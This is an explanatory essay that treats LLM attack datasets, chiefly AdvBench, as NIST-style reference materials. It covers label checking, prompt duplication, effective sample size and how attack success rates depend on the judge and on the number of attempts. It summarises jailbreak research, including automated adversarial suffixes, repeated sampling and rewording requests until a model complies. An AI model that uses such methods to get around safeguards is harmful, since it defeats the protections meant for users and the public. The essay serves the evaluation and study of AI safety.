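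The best-studied genome is HG002, from a man of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry. NIST's *Reference Material 8391* describes how the Coriell Institute grew his cells in one large batch, extracted the DNA, mixed it for more than 48 hours and divided it into 10,728 vials. NIST chose DNA over live cells because cells can mutate each time they divide. Coriell also sells DNA from other batches of the same cell line, but it may differ slightly from the DNA in NIST's vials. The cell line's name is therefore not enough to show that a vial matches NIST's data, much as an attack dataset's name doesn't show which copy somebody used.

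Provenance also covers permission to use the material. According to NIST's *Reference Material 8398*, the report for the consortium's first genome, the donor's consent does not allow companies to use that material in manufacturing products. The consortium chose its later donors partly because they had consented to commercial redistribution.

NIST sequenced several vials of HG002 and found no significant differences between them, except a few in regions prone to sequencing errors. To test stability, it measured the length of the DNA fragments, which became shorter after two weeks at 37 °C. It did not check whether the sequence had changed. This is reasonable because fragmented DNA can still have the correct sequence, but a laboratory that needs long fragments should keep its vial cold.

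Despite this work, NIST calls the entries in its variant list "information values", meaning that it lacks the information to assess their uncertainty, and warns that they can't establish metrological traceability. It also strongly recommends that laboratories inspect a sample of their apparent errors by hand, because some may be errors in the benchmark. Makers of attack datasets could easily give the same advice, since a model's apparent failure may be due to a faulty prompt or label.

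### Benchmark regions

NIST publishes two files for each genome. One lists the variants, and the other lists the benchmark regions, where NIST considers the variant list complete. If a laboratory reports an extra variant inside a benchmark region, that variant counts as a false positive. An extra variant outside these regions may be a laboratory error or something NIST missed, so NIST recommends leaving it out of the score.

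Suppose a laboratory reports 1,000 variants, of which 900 lie inside the regions, while NIST lists 920 there. If 890 match, the laboratory has 10 false positives and has missed 30 variants. The 100 variants outside the regions don't affect its score. An attack dataset usually has no second file showing where its labels can be trusted, so users have to treat every label as equally reliable. Its makers could mark the labels they are prepared to defend and let users score only those prompts.

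Restricting the score to trusted regions creates a bias, because the regions that are easiest to characterize also tend to be the easiest for laboratories to sequence. Wagner, Olson and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads*, extended the benchmark into harder regions. In one set of short-read results, they found eight times as many missed variants as the previous benchmark had revealed. The old benchmark had left out many of the regions where these errors occurred.

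An attack dataset could develop the same bias if its makers kept only the prompts that every reviewer labeled the same way. Its labels would be cleaner, but it would probably lose many borderline requests, where a model's safeguards are hardest to get right.

### Reconciling the sequencing technologies

Different sequencing technologies make different mistakes, so when they agree on a letter, it is probably right. *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* (Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues, 2026) compared four technologies on HG002. Long reads from PacBio and Oxford Nanopore wrongly inserted or dropped letters about a hundred times as often as short reads did. Illumina's short reads made one type of substitution error five times as often as the other technologies did. Short reads also can't distinguish long, nearly identical stretches of the genome, while a long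 read may reach past them into sequence that differs.

The team built a nearly complete sequence of both copies of HG002's genome, mostly from long reads, and used short reads from his parents to determine which copy came from which parent. It then used additional data to search for errors and sorted the proposed corrections into sets by technology and type of error. In the first two rounds of corrections, volunteers examined random examples from several large sets and discussed them in a public GitHub repository. If they judged more than half the examples in a set to be correct, the team generally applied the whole set.

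This review caught at least one serious mistake. Two automated methods had flagged the same 58 regions where the sequence seemed to contain letters from the wrong parent, and the team considered them "high confidence". The volunteers found that 25 were false alarms, so the methods' agreement was much weaker evidence than it had seemed. The team therefore dropped the set, searched with long reads, and found 1,633 sites to correct, including the genuine errors among the original 58.

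Even so, one half is a low bar. If 60% of 1,000 proposed corrections are right, applying all of them fixes 600 errors but may introduce up to 400 new ones. This improves the sequence overall, which is enough for one step in a longer process but not for a finished label set. Hansen and colleagues made 38,037 small corrections over three rounds and excluded the 0.65% of the genome where they still suspected errors. They estimate that the error rate fell from about one in two million letters to one in eight million, but warn that their estimation method misses some kinds of error.

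They also compared the new sequence with v4.2.1, the consortium's main variant benchmark at the time. Outside the duplicated parts of the genome, 219 disagreements remained, and nearly all were errors in v4.2.1. In a random sample of 20, the team found two errors in the new sequence and one site where the donor's cells may differ from one another. Another 1,015 differences remained within the duplicated parts, and a second sample of 20 suggested that v4.2.1 should not have included these sites in its benchmark regions. Even a careful producer can therefore make labeling errors and misjudge which of its labels are reliable.

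### Releases and what they changed

NIST gives each version of the benchmark a number and puts updated files in a new directory, so a laboratory can state exactly which version it used. Proffitt (2020) reported in *Truth Challenge v2* that v4.2 increased the share of the standard reference genome inside the benchmark regions from 85% to 92%. NIST also removed some regions that it had wrongly included in the previous version.

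The 92% is a share of a reference genome that was itself incomplete. Hansen and colleagues calculated that v4.2.1 covers only 85.2% of HG002's full genome, leaving out some highly repetitive arrays that nobody can yet sequence reliably. The makers of an attack dataset may have the same problem when they report that it covers every harm category, because they can only mean every category in their own list.

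The latest benchmark for HG002, v5.0q, comes from the complete sequence that Hansen and colleagues built, whereas earlier versions combined variant calls from several technologies. The new sequence adds 701 million letters of the non-sex chromosomes, along with the X and Y chromosomes, that v4.2.1 lacked. But even an up-to-date list of variants is incomplete. The team found 66,544 errors in an older HG002 sequence by comparing it with the new one, and only 30,505 of them were in regions covered by a draft variant benchmark made from the new sequence.

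The status of v5.0q is less clear. DNAnexus' *Genome in a Bottle (GIAB)*, from a company that hosts copies of the data, says that v5.0q has replaced v4.2.1 for HG002 but also calls it a draft. NIST's own page, last updated in September 2025, still offers v4.2.1 for all seven genomes and mentions only preliminary drafts based on the new sequence. Users therefore have to choose between v4.2.1, which DNAnexus treats as replaced, and v5.0q, which neither page describes as final. Meanwhile, the consortium has moved on to tumors. In May 2026, its co-leader Justin Zook announced benchmarks for a pancreatic cancer cell line (Zook's *New GIAB preprint about HG008 assembly and new benchmarks*).

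The paperwork can also fall behind the data. NIST's 2024 report for the HG002 vial describes v3.3.2, which NIST's website lists as deprecated. The report links to a folder named "latest", whose contents can change while the report stays the same. Version numbers can also cause confusion. NIST's *Challenging Medically-Relevant Genes Benchmark Set* (2021) is a data record numbered 1.0.1, but the benchmark it contains is v1.00, so anyone who cites "version 1" has to say which they mean.

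NIST also asks outsiders to test a draft before it becomes official. *Q100 Variant Benchmarkset External Evaluation* (Olson, 2024) invited laboratories to submit their variant lists for HG002. NIST would compare each list with the draft, and the laboratory would then examine 50 to 100 of the disputed small variants by hand. Olson stressed that the exercise was meant to evaluate the benchmark, not the laboratories. NIST wanted participants with complementary methods so that they would find different kinds of errors.

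A catalog could organize a similar review of an attack dataset within a few weeks. It would send the disputed prompts to people who had not worked on the dataset and ask them whether the label or the challenger was wrong. This finds errors efficiently, but it misses errors that the draft and the challengers share, and it doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset.

### Certified answers for software

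NIST also certifies values for datasets that involve no physical material. Its Statistical Reference Datasets are files of numbers with certified results for calculations such as standard deviations and regressions, which people use to test statistical software. One file contains only the numbers 10000001, 10000003 and 10000002, whose standard deviation is exactly 1. Software that keeps too few digits can get this wrong, because it may have to subtract two very large, nearly equal numbers. For linear regression, NIST calculated with 500 digits and rounded the results to 15. Unlike a standard deviation, which anyone can recompute from its definition, the harmfulness of a prompt has no agreed definition from which to compute it.

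### How many prompts to check

When the assigned value is a class, a producer can estimate the share of defective units. Statisticians call this inspection by attributes because each unit either passes or fails. ISO 33406 exempts materials from a test of whether the units are alike if the producer assigned a class to each unit individually, as the makers of many attack datasets do with their labels. Checking a sample is still worthwhile because it shows how often the labels are wrong.

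Suppose a share *p* of the prompts in a large dataset have a defect, such as a wrong label. The chance that one randomly drawn prompt is fine is 1 − p, so the chance that *n* prompts are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a reviewer checks 60 prompts and finds no defect, the 95% upper confidence limit on the defect rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. The true rate may be zero, but the sample doesn't rule out a rate of almost one in twenty. To lower the limit to 1%, the reviewer would have to check about 299 prompts and find no defect.

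| Prompts checked, no defects found | 95% upper limit on the defect rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row shows why checking a class takes a larger sample than checking a quantity. NIST tested arsenic in eight bottles of rice flour, and each result showed how much a bottle differed from the others. If eight bottles had instead passed a pass-or-fail test, almost a third of all the bottles could still have been bad. For this reason, according to the overview, producers of qualitative materials can be expected to do little more than check for gross problems. Curators of attack datasets can check more items because reading a prompt doesn't use it up. One person can probably check 299 short prompts in a day or two, so stopping at 20 is hard to justify.

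The formula is slightly too pessimistic for small datasets. If a reviewer samples 60 prompts from a dataset of 200 and finds no defects, the limit is 8 defective prompts, or 4.0%. Finding one defect among the 60 has a larger effect, raising the limit to 7.7%. Correcting that prompt doesn't bring the limit back to 4.9%, because the sample has shown that the dataset contains defects. The reviewer would have to correct the rest of the dataset too and then draw a new sample.

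The calculation also requires a random sample. The first 60 rows are unsuitable because makers often sort prompts by category or put their best examples first. Even a random sample gives little information about each category. If the 60 prompts fall evenly into ten harm categories, each has only six, and the limit for any one category is 39%. A user who cares mainly about fraud needs a separate sample of fraud prompts.

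The reviewer also has to be reliable. If a reviewer notices only 70% of the defects, a clean sample of 60 gives a limit of about 7.0% (4.9% divided by 0.7). The makers can estimate this share by adding known defects to the sample. A reviewer who sees the original label before deciding will probably notice fewer defects, so it is better to hide it until the reviewer has chosen a label.

### When experts disagree about harm

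This assumes that reviewers agree on what a defect is. A dataset might label a request for help with scanning a network as cybercrime. A security engineer may call the label wrong, since administrators routinely scan their own networks, while a policy reviewer may accept it. If the engineer rejects 9 of 60 labels and the policy reviewer rejects none, the engineer will estimate a defect rate of 15% and the policy reviewer will report an upper limit of 4.9%. Both calculations are correct, but checking another thousand prompts wouldn't resolve the disagreement because the reviewers define a defect differently.

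One solution is to define a defect by a procedure, such as a label that at least two of three named reviewers reject under a dated policy. The upper limit then applies to that procedure, much as a value for extractable lead applies to one extraction method. Other reviewers might get a different rate, so the makers should publish the policy and say how they chose the reviewers.

The makers can also publish the votes. If six of ten reviewers choose fraud, three choose privacy and one considers the prompt harmless, the shares look like the class probabilities that Bilson and colleagues propose. These shares could result from a vague prompt that leaves all the reviewers unsure, and a clearer prompt or policy would then help. They could also result from reviewers who are each quite sure but disagree about what counts as harm. Adding reviewers would then measure the disagreement more precisely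 without resolving it.

Even the HG002 vial contains cases like this. Hansen and colleagues mention 85 positions where between 5 and 30% of the DNA has a different letter from the rest, because the donor's cells were not all identical. More sequencing gives a better estimate of the shares, but it doesn't reduce these positions to one correct letter. NIST now has a separate benchmark for such variants, and the makers of an attack dataset could likewise put contested prompts in a separate file with the votes attached. Evaluators could then leave those prompts out of the main score without losing them.

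## AdvBench: a standard attack dataset without a certificate

AdvBench was a by-product of research on an attack method. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented a way to search automatically for a suffix, a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. They made AdvBench, a list of requests that models normally refuse, to measure how often the suffixes worked.

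AdvBench began with 50 handwritten requests, called behaviors. An uncensored version of the Vicuna language model, shown five of these at a time, wrote more, bringing the total to 520. A model that has just read five examples tends to produce something similar, which probably explains much of the repetition that critics later found.

Zou and colleagues wanted requests that most models would refuse if asked directly, and said they did not want to start a debate about what models should be allowed to write. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the plain requests and with 86.6% when the attackers could try several suffixes on each. AdvBench suits this kind of before-and-after comparison because the requests are the same in both conditions. The paper offers much less support for using AdvBench to measure how safe a model is in general. Zou and colleagues also warned that the list might need to change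 as developers changed their rules on what models may write.

Papers report different sizes for AdvBench. The main text of the original paper gives 500 behaviors and 500 harmful strings, which are exact sentences for a model to reproduce. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) gives 520 of each. *DiffuGuard* (2025) used a third party's copy from Hugging Face and reports 500 behaviors, so a reader can't tell whether that copy lacked 20 items or the figure came from the original paper.

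### How AdvBench became a default

In January 2025, *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* described AdvBench as the most widely used dataset of malicious instructions. It is still common. *For Research Purpose Only*, a November 2026 paper on jailbreaking, uses a 50-behavior subset as its main benchmark because earlier work on black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send prompts and read the responses, used it most often. This choice is sensible for a team that wants to compare its attack with older ones, but when every team reasons this way, a dataset can remain the standard for years without anyone checking its contents.

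*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) checked AdvBench fairly early. It removed duplicates from several attack datasets, partly by hand and partly with software, and counted the remaining behaviors, treating different phrasings of a request as the same behavior. By this count, AdvBench contains only 58 unique behaviors.

Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, who helped make AdvBench, were also authors of *HarmBench*, so the low count is not just a rival's criticism. However, the count appeared in an appendix to a paper about a different dataset, where many AdvBench users would never see it. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the 520 behaviors as "distinct" and relies on their diversity to estimate which parts of a model matter for safety. When NIST withdrew the sodium value for its rice flour, it revised the flour's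 certificate, where careful customers knew to look, but AdvBench has no equivalent document.

### Later datasets and shared ancestry

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. They also criticized a prompt about eco-terrorism that asks for an attack that would damage the environment, apparently because the model that wrote it misunderstood the word. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, complained that many existing datasets contain duplicates and requests that no model could fulfill.

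Each of these groups made a new dataset, but none started entirely from scratch:

| Dataset | Harmful prompts | Relation to AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 | 200 "standard" behaviors modeled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition dataset |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench or the same competition, 55 new |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | About 10% from AdvBench, 70% new, the rest from other sources |

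HarmBench imitates AdvBench's format but writes its own behaviors, using a summary of four AI companies' usage policies as a guide. The other two datasets reuse a selection of AdvBench's items and try to exclude duplicates and unanswerable requests.

The overlap is small enough that results on JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT are still partly new evidence. Suppose a model complies with 20% of the prompts in all three datasets, and its developer then trains it to refuse every AdvBench prompt but nothing else. Its attack success rate would fall to zero on AdvBench, about 16% on JailbreakBench and about 18% on StrongREJECT. An evaluator would see improvement on all three datasets because the other two share some prompts with AdvBench.

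This kind of reuse has become more common. Röttger and colleagues found it in 10 of 43 safety datasets from 2023 and 34 of 59 from 2024. Ten of those 34 consisted entirely of older entries. Several datasets in a catalog may therefore share prompts, so someone who chooses three to get three independent results should first check where the prompts came from.

JailbreakBench makes this easy because each row lists the source of its prompt. An evaluator who has already run AdvBench can drop the 18 shared prompts and report the other 82 separately. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) similarly excluded 25 StrongREJECT prompts taken directly from AdvBench, which they had already tested, and used only the remaining 288.

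Two datasets can still share assumptions after their shared prompts are removed. *For Research Purpose Only* uses 80 HarmBench behaviors as an external check on its AdvBench results. The check is useful because HarmBench has its own classifier for scoring responses, but any of the 80 that are standard behaviors are modeled on the kind of request AdvBench contains. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of red-teamers, found that those who reused datasets also adopted the datasets' definitions of harm and rarely questioned them. One interviewee did complain that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially.

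Peer review of JailbreakBench, a newer dataset, doesn't extend to AdvBench either. JailbreakBench appeared in the NeurIPS datasets track in 2024, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). Its reviewers assessed a dataset that included 18 AdvBench prompts, which gives no assurance about the other 502 prompts in AdvBench.

### Measuring the repetition

Golchin and Wetter measured how similar the prompts are to one another. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. A prompt counts as unique at a given threshold if its similarity to every other prompt in the dataset is below that threshold.

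At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the AdvBench prompts were near-identical to another prompt. More than 11% were almost exact copies, with a similarity of at least 0.99. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems.

HarmBench had a much lower rate of near-duplicates than AdvBench. At the 0.85 threshold, 16% of its 200 standard behaviors had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of the same size.

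Both authors work at Labelbox, a data-labeling company that might benefit if its customers lost confidence in free public datasets. This is a reason to check their interpretation carefully, but the similarity figures are easy to reproduce because the datasets and the embedding model are public.

The comparison with math problems is somewhat unfair to AdvBench. A GSM8K problem is usually a short story with its own people and objects, while an AdvBench prompt is a single short command, often with the same opening as dozens of others. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should reduce the effect of these shared openings but may not eliminate it. HarmBench's standard behaviors are a better comparison because they are also short harmful requests. A smaller dataset has fewer pairs that could match, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 84% unique and 11%.

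The result also depends heavily on the threshold, and there is no generally accepted one. Golchin and Wetter chose 0.90 for their experiments and kept one prompt from each group of duplicates, which left 207 of the 520 AdvBench prompts and all 200 HarmBench behaviors. A reader could therefore say that HarmBench has a noticeable duplication problem at 0.85 or none worth correcting at 0.90. AdvBench shows a lot of repetition at every reasonable threshold, although over 400 prompts or fewer than 100 could remain, depending on the threshold.

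Mazeika and colleagues arrived at a much lower figure than Golchin and Wetter (58 versus 207) because they counted behaviors rather than unique prompts. Two requests for bomb-making instructions with quite different wording would be one behavior but could be two unique prompts. The lower figure is better for judging how many kinds of harm AdvBench covers, while the higher one is more useful to someone who also cares whether a model responds consistently to different wordings.

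### How much information 520 prompts contain

Repetition matters because evaluators usually calculate the uncertainty of an attack success rate as if every prompt were independent. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a rate of 10%, 520 independent prompts give a margin of ±2.6 percentage points. If the prompts contain only as much information as 200 independent ones, the margin is ±4.2 points. An evaluator who reports "10% ± 2.6" would then overstate the precision considerably, even if every response was scored correctly.

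To find the effective number of prompts, an evaluator needs to know how alike the results are within each group of similar prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The effective number of prompts is *n* divided by DEFF. If ρ is 0, a model's response to one prompt gives no information about its response to a similar one, so every prompt counts fully. If ρ is 1, the model either complies with the whole group or refuses all of it, so each group counts as one prompt.

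With 58 behaviors, the average AdvBench group has about nine prompts. The table shows how the margin then depends on ρ, assuming a success rate of 10%:

| Correlation within groups (ρ) | Effective number of prompts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | ±2.6 points |
| 0.2 | about 200 | ±4.2 points |
| 0.5 | about 104 | ±5.8 points |
| 1 | 58 | ±7.7 points |

So even a weak correlation reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 200. Counting each of the 207 groups formed at Golchin and Wetter's threshold as one prompt gives a similar answer. These figures are approximate, partly because the formula works best for groups of equal size. AdvBench's groups are uneven, with 24 prompts about bombs alone, so the true loss is probably somewhat larger.

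The correlation differs between models and attacks, so AdvBench's makers could not have printed a single effective size on a certificate. The correlation is also likely to be below 1. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded the requests slightly and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. Similar prompts can therefore get different responses, so a second wording adds some information. An evaluator can estimate the correlation from the results, or use software that calculates clustered standard errors directly. *evalci* (2026), which describes one such program, cites earlier work in which the clustered errors were more than three times as large as the usual ones. That example involved repeated responses to the same question, which are probably more correlated than responses to similar prompts.

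The correction would leave the original paper's main result intact. On a Llama 2 model, a single suffix worked on 84 of 100 behaviors that Zou and colleagues had not used to develop it, while the best earlier method worked on 35. No plausible amount of repetition would explain a gap that wide. In another test, with a separate suffix optimized for each of the first 100 behaviors, the rates were 56% for the new method and 45% for the earlier one. Treated as separate samples, these results differ by 11 points with a margin of error of about ±14, even if all 100 behaviors are independent. The difference was therefore already uncertain, and repetition only adds to that uncertainty.

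Repetition also makes a test on new behaviors easier than it appears. Zou and colleagues developed each shared suffix on 25 behaviors. If one of the 100 test behaviors was a rewording of one of those 25, success on it does not show that the suffix works on a new kind of request.

Subsets can have the same problem, since several prompts in a small sample may come from the same group. But the main problem with the 50-behavior version is its small size. Even if all 50 prompts were independent, the margin of error at a 10% success rate would be about ±8 points, too wide to distinguish a model at 8% from one at 12%.

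### Why repetition is worse in a dataset than in a jar

NIST wants every bottle of rice flour to be alike because a customer relies on a single bottle. An evaluator, in contrast, runs many prompts and uses the result to draw a conclusion about a much larger set of harmful requests that users might make, so a second prompt that closely resembles the first adds little. If all 24 requests for bomb-making instructions fail, the evaluator has learned quite a lot about such requests but almost nothing about requests for help with fraud.

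A copy of the whole dataset is the closer equivalent to a bottle. Two people who download AdvBench should get the same prompts, so the uncertainty over whether *DiffuGuard* used 500 or 520 is a failure of homogeneity between copies. The prompts within each copy should still differ from one another.

Repetition can also shift the success rate itself. A model that complies with only the bomb prompts scores 4.6%, because they make up that share of AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates make models look safer than they are. This is true if models usually refuse the most repeated requests, but duplicates could make a model that tends to comply with those requests look less safe than it is. Giving each group of similar prompts the same total weight would solve this, but somebody would have to decide which prompts belong together.

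### Whether the prompts behave like real misuse

Even with every duplicate removed, AdvBench might not be commutable, meaning that models might not respond to its prompts as they do to real harmful requests. Suppose one model complies with 2% of the AdvBench prompts and another with 10%. If AdvBench is commutable for these models, the second should also comply more often when real users try to misuse it. But if the first has only learned to recognize the style of AdvBench, it could comply with real users' harmful requests more often than the second, despite its better score.

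Zou and colleagues needed prompts that models would refuse when asked directly, and the easiest way to get a refusal is to state the harmful purpose openly. This made the prompts suitable for testing adversarial suffixes, but many people who want to misuse a model would presumably be less explicit.

Golchin and Wetter make the same argument, based on the most common words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench. They also report that the results changed sharply when they removed overtly alarming wording. This is good evidence that scores on AdvBench depend on wording that a real attacker could avoid. It doesn't show how often attackers do avoid it, because the researchers compared the original prompts with their own rewrites, not with prompts from actual misuse.

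A proper test of commutability would need a sample of real malicious requests. Researchers could give these requests and the AdvBench prompts to the same models, score the responses the same way, and check whether the two sets of results follow a consistent relationship. As with blood serum, the answer would apply only to the models tested and similar ones, and a new training method could change it. Röttger and colleagues found very few safety datasets made from natural conversations with models, and recommended drawing on public collections of real chats. These collections would be a good place to start, although they may contain few requests from people planning serious harm.

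JailbreakBench includes a simpler check. For each harmful prompt, Chao and colleagues wrote a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that illegally used donations. A model that refuses both may be reacting to the topic or to certain words, so its refusal of the harmful prompt is weaker evidence that it can recognize harm. This check can show that a model refuses too much, but not how it would respond to a harmful request in innocent language.

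Real misuse also differs from AdvBench in what an attacker stands to gain. *HarmBench* reports that one author could find answers to half of 20 random AdvBench behaviors with Google. With so few behaviors, the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. But if it is near half, many successful attacks on AdvBench would give an attacker little that a search engine doesn't.

### Reasons to keep using AdvBench

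AdvBench is still useful despite these problems, mainly because researchers who develop a new attack in 2026 can compare it with several years of published results. A better dataset would take years to build up a similar record. The comparison is fair only if both papers used the same prompts and scoring method, so the new paper should list the prompts it ran. It should also include results on a less repetitive dataset, because an attack could do well on AdvBench mainly by working on a few heavily repeated requests.

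AdvBench is also easy to run as a regression test, which developers repeat after each change to check that nothing has broken. In Golchin and Wetter's experiments, GPT-4o complied with none of the 207 deduplicated prompts in their original wording. If a new version of such a model complied with ten of them, its developer would have a good reason to investigate before releasing it. Repetitive prompts do little harm here because the developer is comparing a model with its own earlier version and doesn't need to estimate a compliance rate for all harmful requests.

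A clean result is much less informative. The prompts have been public since 2023, so a developer may have trained a model on them, deliberately or not. Many models also have almost no room to improve their scores. Five of the ten models that Golchin and Wetter tested complied with fewer than 1% of the original prompts, and the highest rate was 18%, for Grok 4. AdvBench can still reveal a serious safeguard failure in these five models, but it can't show which of them is safest.

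## Attack success rates: what value could be certified

A list of attack prompts has no success rate until somebody sends it to a system and judges the responses. Attack success rate is the number that most red-teaming papers report, and it would be the obvious counterpart to the arsenic content on a certificate for rice flour, except that the flour contains arsenic whether or not anyone measures it.

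In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw about which system is safer or which attack works better. Their reasons also bear on what a dataset's producer could certify.

### What the rate is supposed to estimate

They start with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about future patients, so they use these percentages to estimate survival in the whole patient population. Statisticians call the population value the estimand, which corresponds to what metrologists call the measurand. For an attack success rate, the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds, written α.

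This probability has no definite value until someone specifies a threat model. For Chouldechova and colleagues, a threat model has three parts: a success criterion, which defines an undesirable response; a distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often; and the conditions, such as the attackers' access to the system. In a test, the dataset's prompts stand in for the distribution of goals and the judge for the success criterion, and either can be a poor substitute.

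A meaningful comparison needs conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands are worth comparing. Ranking two treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other makes no sense, however many patients took part. The comparison also needs measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. Even an accurate measurement is useless if the definition is bad. A team could define an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and count such responses perfectly, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

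### "Harmful" prompts that break no policy

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 prompts from *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Junjie Chu and others' 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. Chu's team had developed ten prompts for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, which it drew from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. As a baseline, the team sent each prompt once without a jailbreak. Baseline success rates ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories.

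These models complied with a third to a half of the requests labeled harmful without any persuasion, probably because many of those requests were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid under any reasonable reading.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They concluded that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would clearly not violate it for two. Most of the prompts asked whether the model could do something rather than telling it to. When one asked whether Llama 3 could write policy proposals for a candidate, the model asked for more details, which doesn't violate the policy. Two prompts didn't include the word "political", so a model could take them for questions about marketing.

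The 2024 paper reported success rates above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. But a model that answered eight of the ten prompts would score 0.80 even though at most one of those answers would clearly violate the policy.

Chouldechova and colleagues made these assessments themselves, and other readers might classify some of the seven borderline prompts differently. They also examined only one category this closely, so the share of unsuitable prompts among the other 150 prompts is unknown. But they published their reasons for each of the ten, so a reader who disagrees can see exactly where.

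Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories, because dataset makers rarely try to make the categories equally difficult. If a model has a higher attack success rate on adult content than on hate speech, it may be more vulnerable there, or the prompts about adult content may be milder.

### One attempt or 392

The number of attempts also changes the estimand. In another paper that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new attack method had a success rate of 0.89 and an older one had 0.31 on the same model. For the older method, the researchers generated and judged one final response per prompt. For the new method, they generated 392 responses per prompt and judged the one that an automated scorer ranked highest. The new method's rate is therefore roughly the share of prompts for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded.

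If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per attempt | At least one in 50 | At least one in 392 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |

A prompt that works once in a hundred attempts therefore almost always counts as a success under the second rule and almost never under the first. Both rules can be reasonable, since some attackers have time for hundreds of attempts and others don't. But the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 can't show that the new method is better.

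The average alone also isn't enough to convert one kind of rate into the other. Imagine 100 prompts, of which 20 always succeed and 80 always fail. The rate is 20% for both one attempt and 49 attempts. If each prompt instead succeeds 20% of the time, the rate for one attempt is still 20%, but the rate for 49 attempts is practically 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made a Llama 2 model's responses more random. The rate for one attempt stayed near 20% under most settings, while the rate for 49 attempts rose.

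They also sent the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, again without a jailbreak. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best method in the 2024 comparison had scored 0.88 on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone may explain much of the elaborate methods' success.

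### A rate belongs to the whole procedure

An attack success rate is thus a property of the prompts, the system version, its settings, the number of attempts and the judge together. Some of these are hard to hold constant even when researchers try. Chouldechova and colleagues used one configuration that should have produced the same text every time, but the output occasionally changed between runs. They suspect the cause was how their software split the model across several processors.

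Producers of reference materials can certify a value even when it depends on the procedure, as extractable lead does, because other laboratories can buy the same acid, follow the same steps and expect a similar result. Evaluators can't always repeat a measurement of attack success rate, because a company may have withdrawn the model or replaced it with a new version under the same name.

Repeating the procedure also guarantees less in AI testing. For a broad concept such as safety, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary to make results comparable. If a developer has trained a new version of a system on the benchmark, the new version gets a better score on the same test, but that score doesn't show that the system has improved. And a company that wants to compare toxic output in English and French needs one definition of toxicity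 but a different test for each language.

A producer could respect both points by claiming only what the procedure supports. An attack success rate of 12% for a named model under a fixed procedure is as legitimate as a figure for extractable lead, as long as nobody presents it as a measure of the model's safety. Similarly, anyone who uses extractable lead to estimate how much lead a crop will absorb has to show separately that the extraction predicts it.

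### How judge errors change the rate

The judge is the part of the procedure whose effect is easiest to calculate. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

With one attempt per prompt, real successes make up a share α of the responses, and the judge counts TPR·α of them. Failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge wrongly counts FPR·(1 − α). The expected attack success rate is the sum of the two:

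E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors are mostly failures counted as successes on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second.

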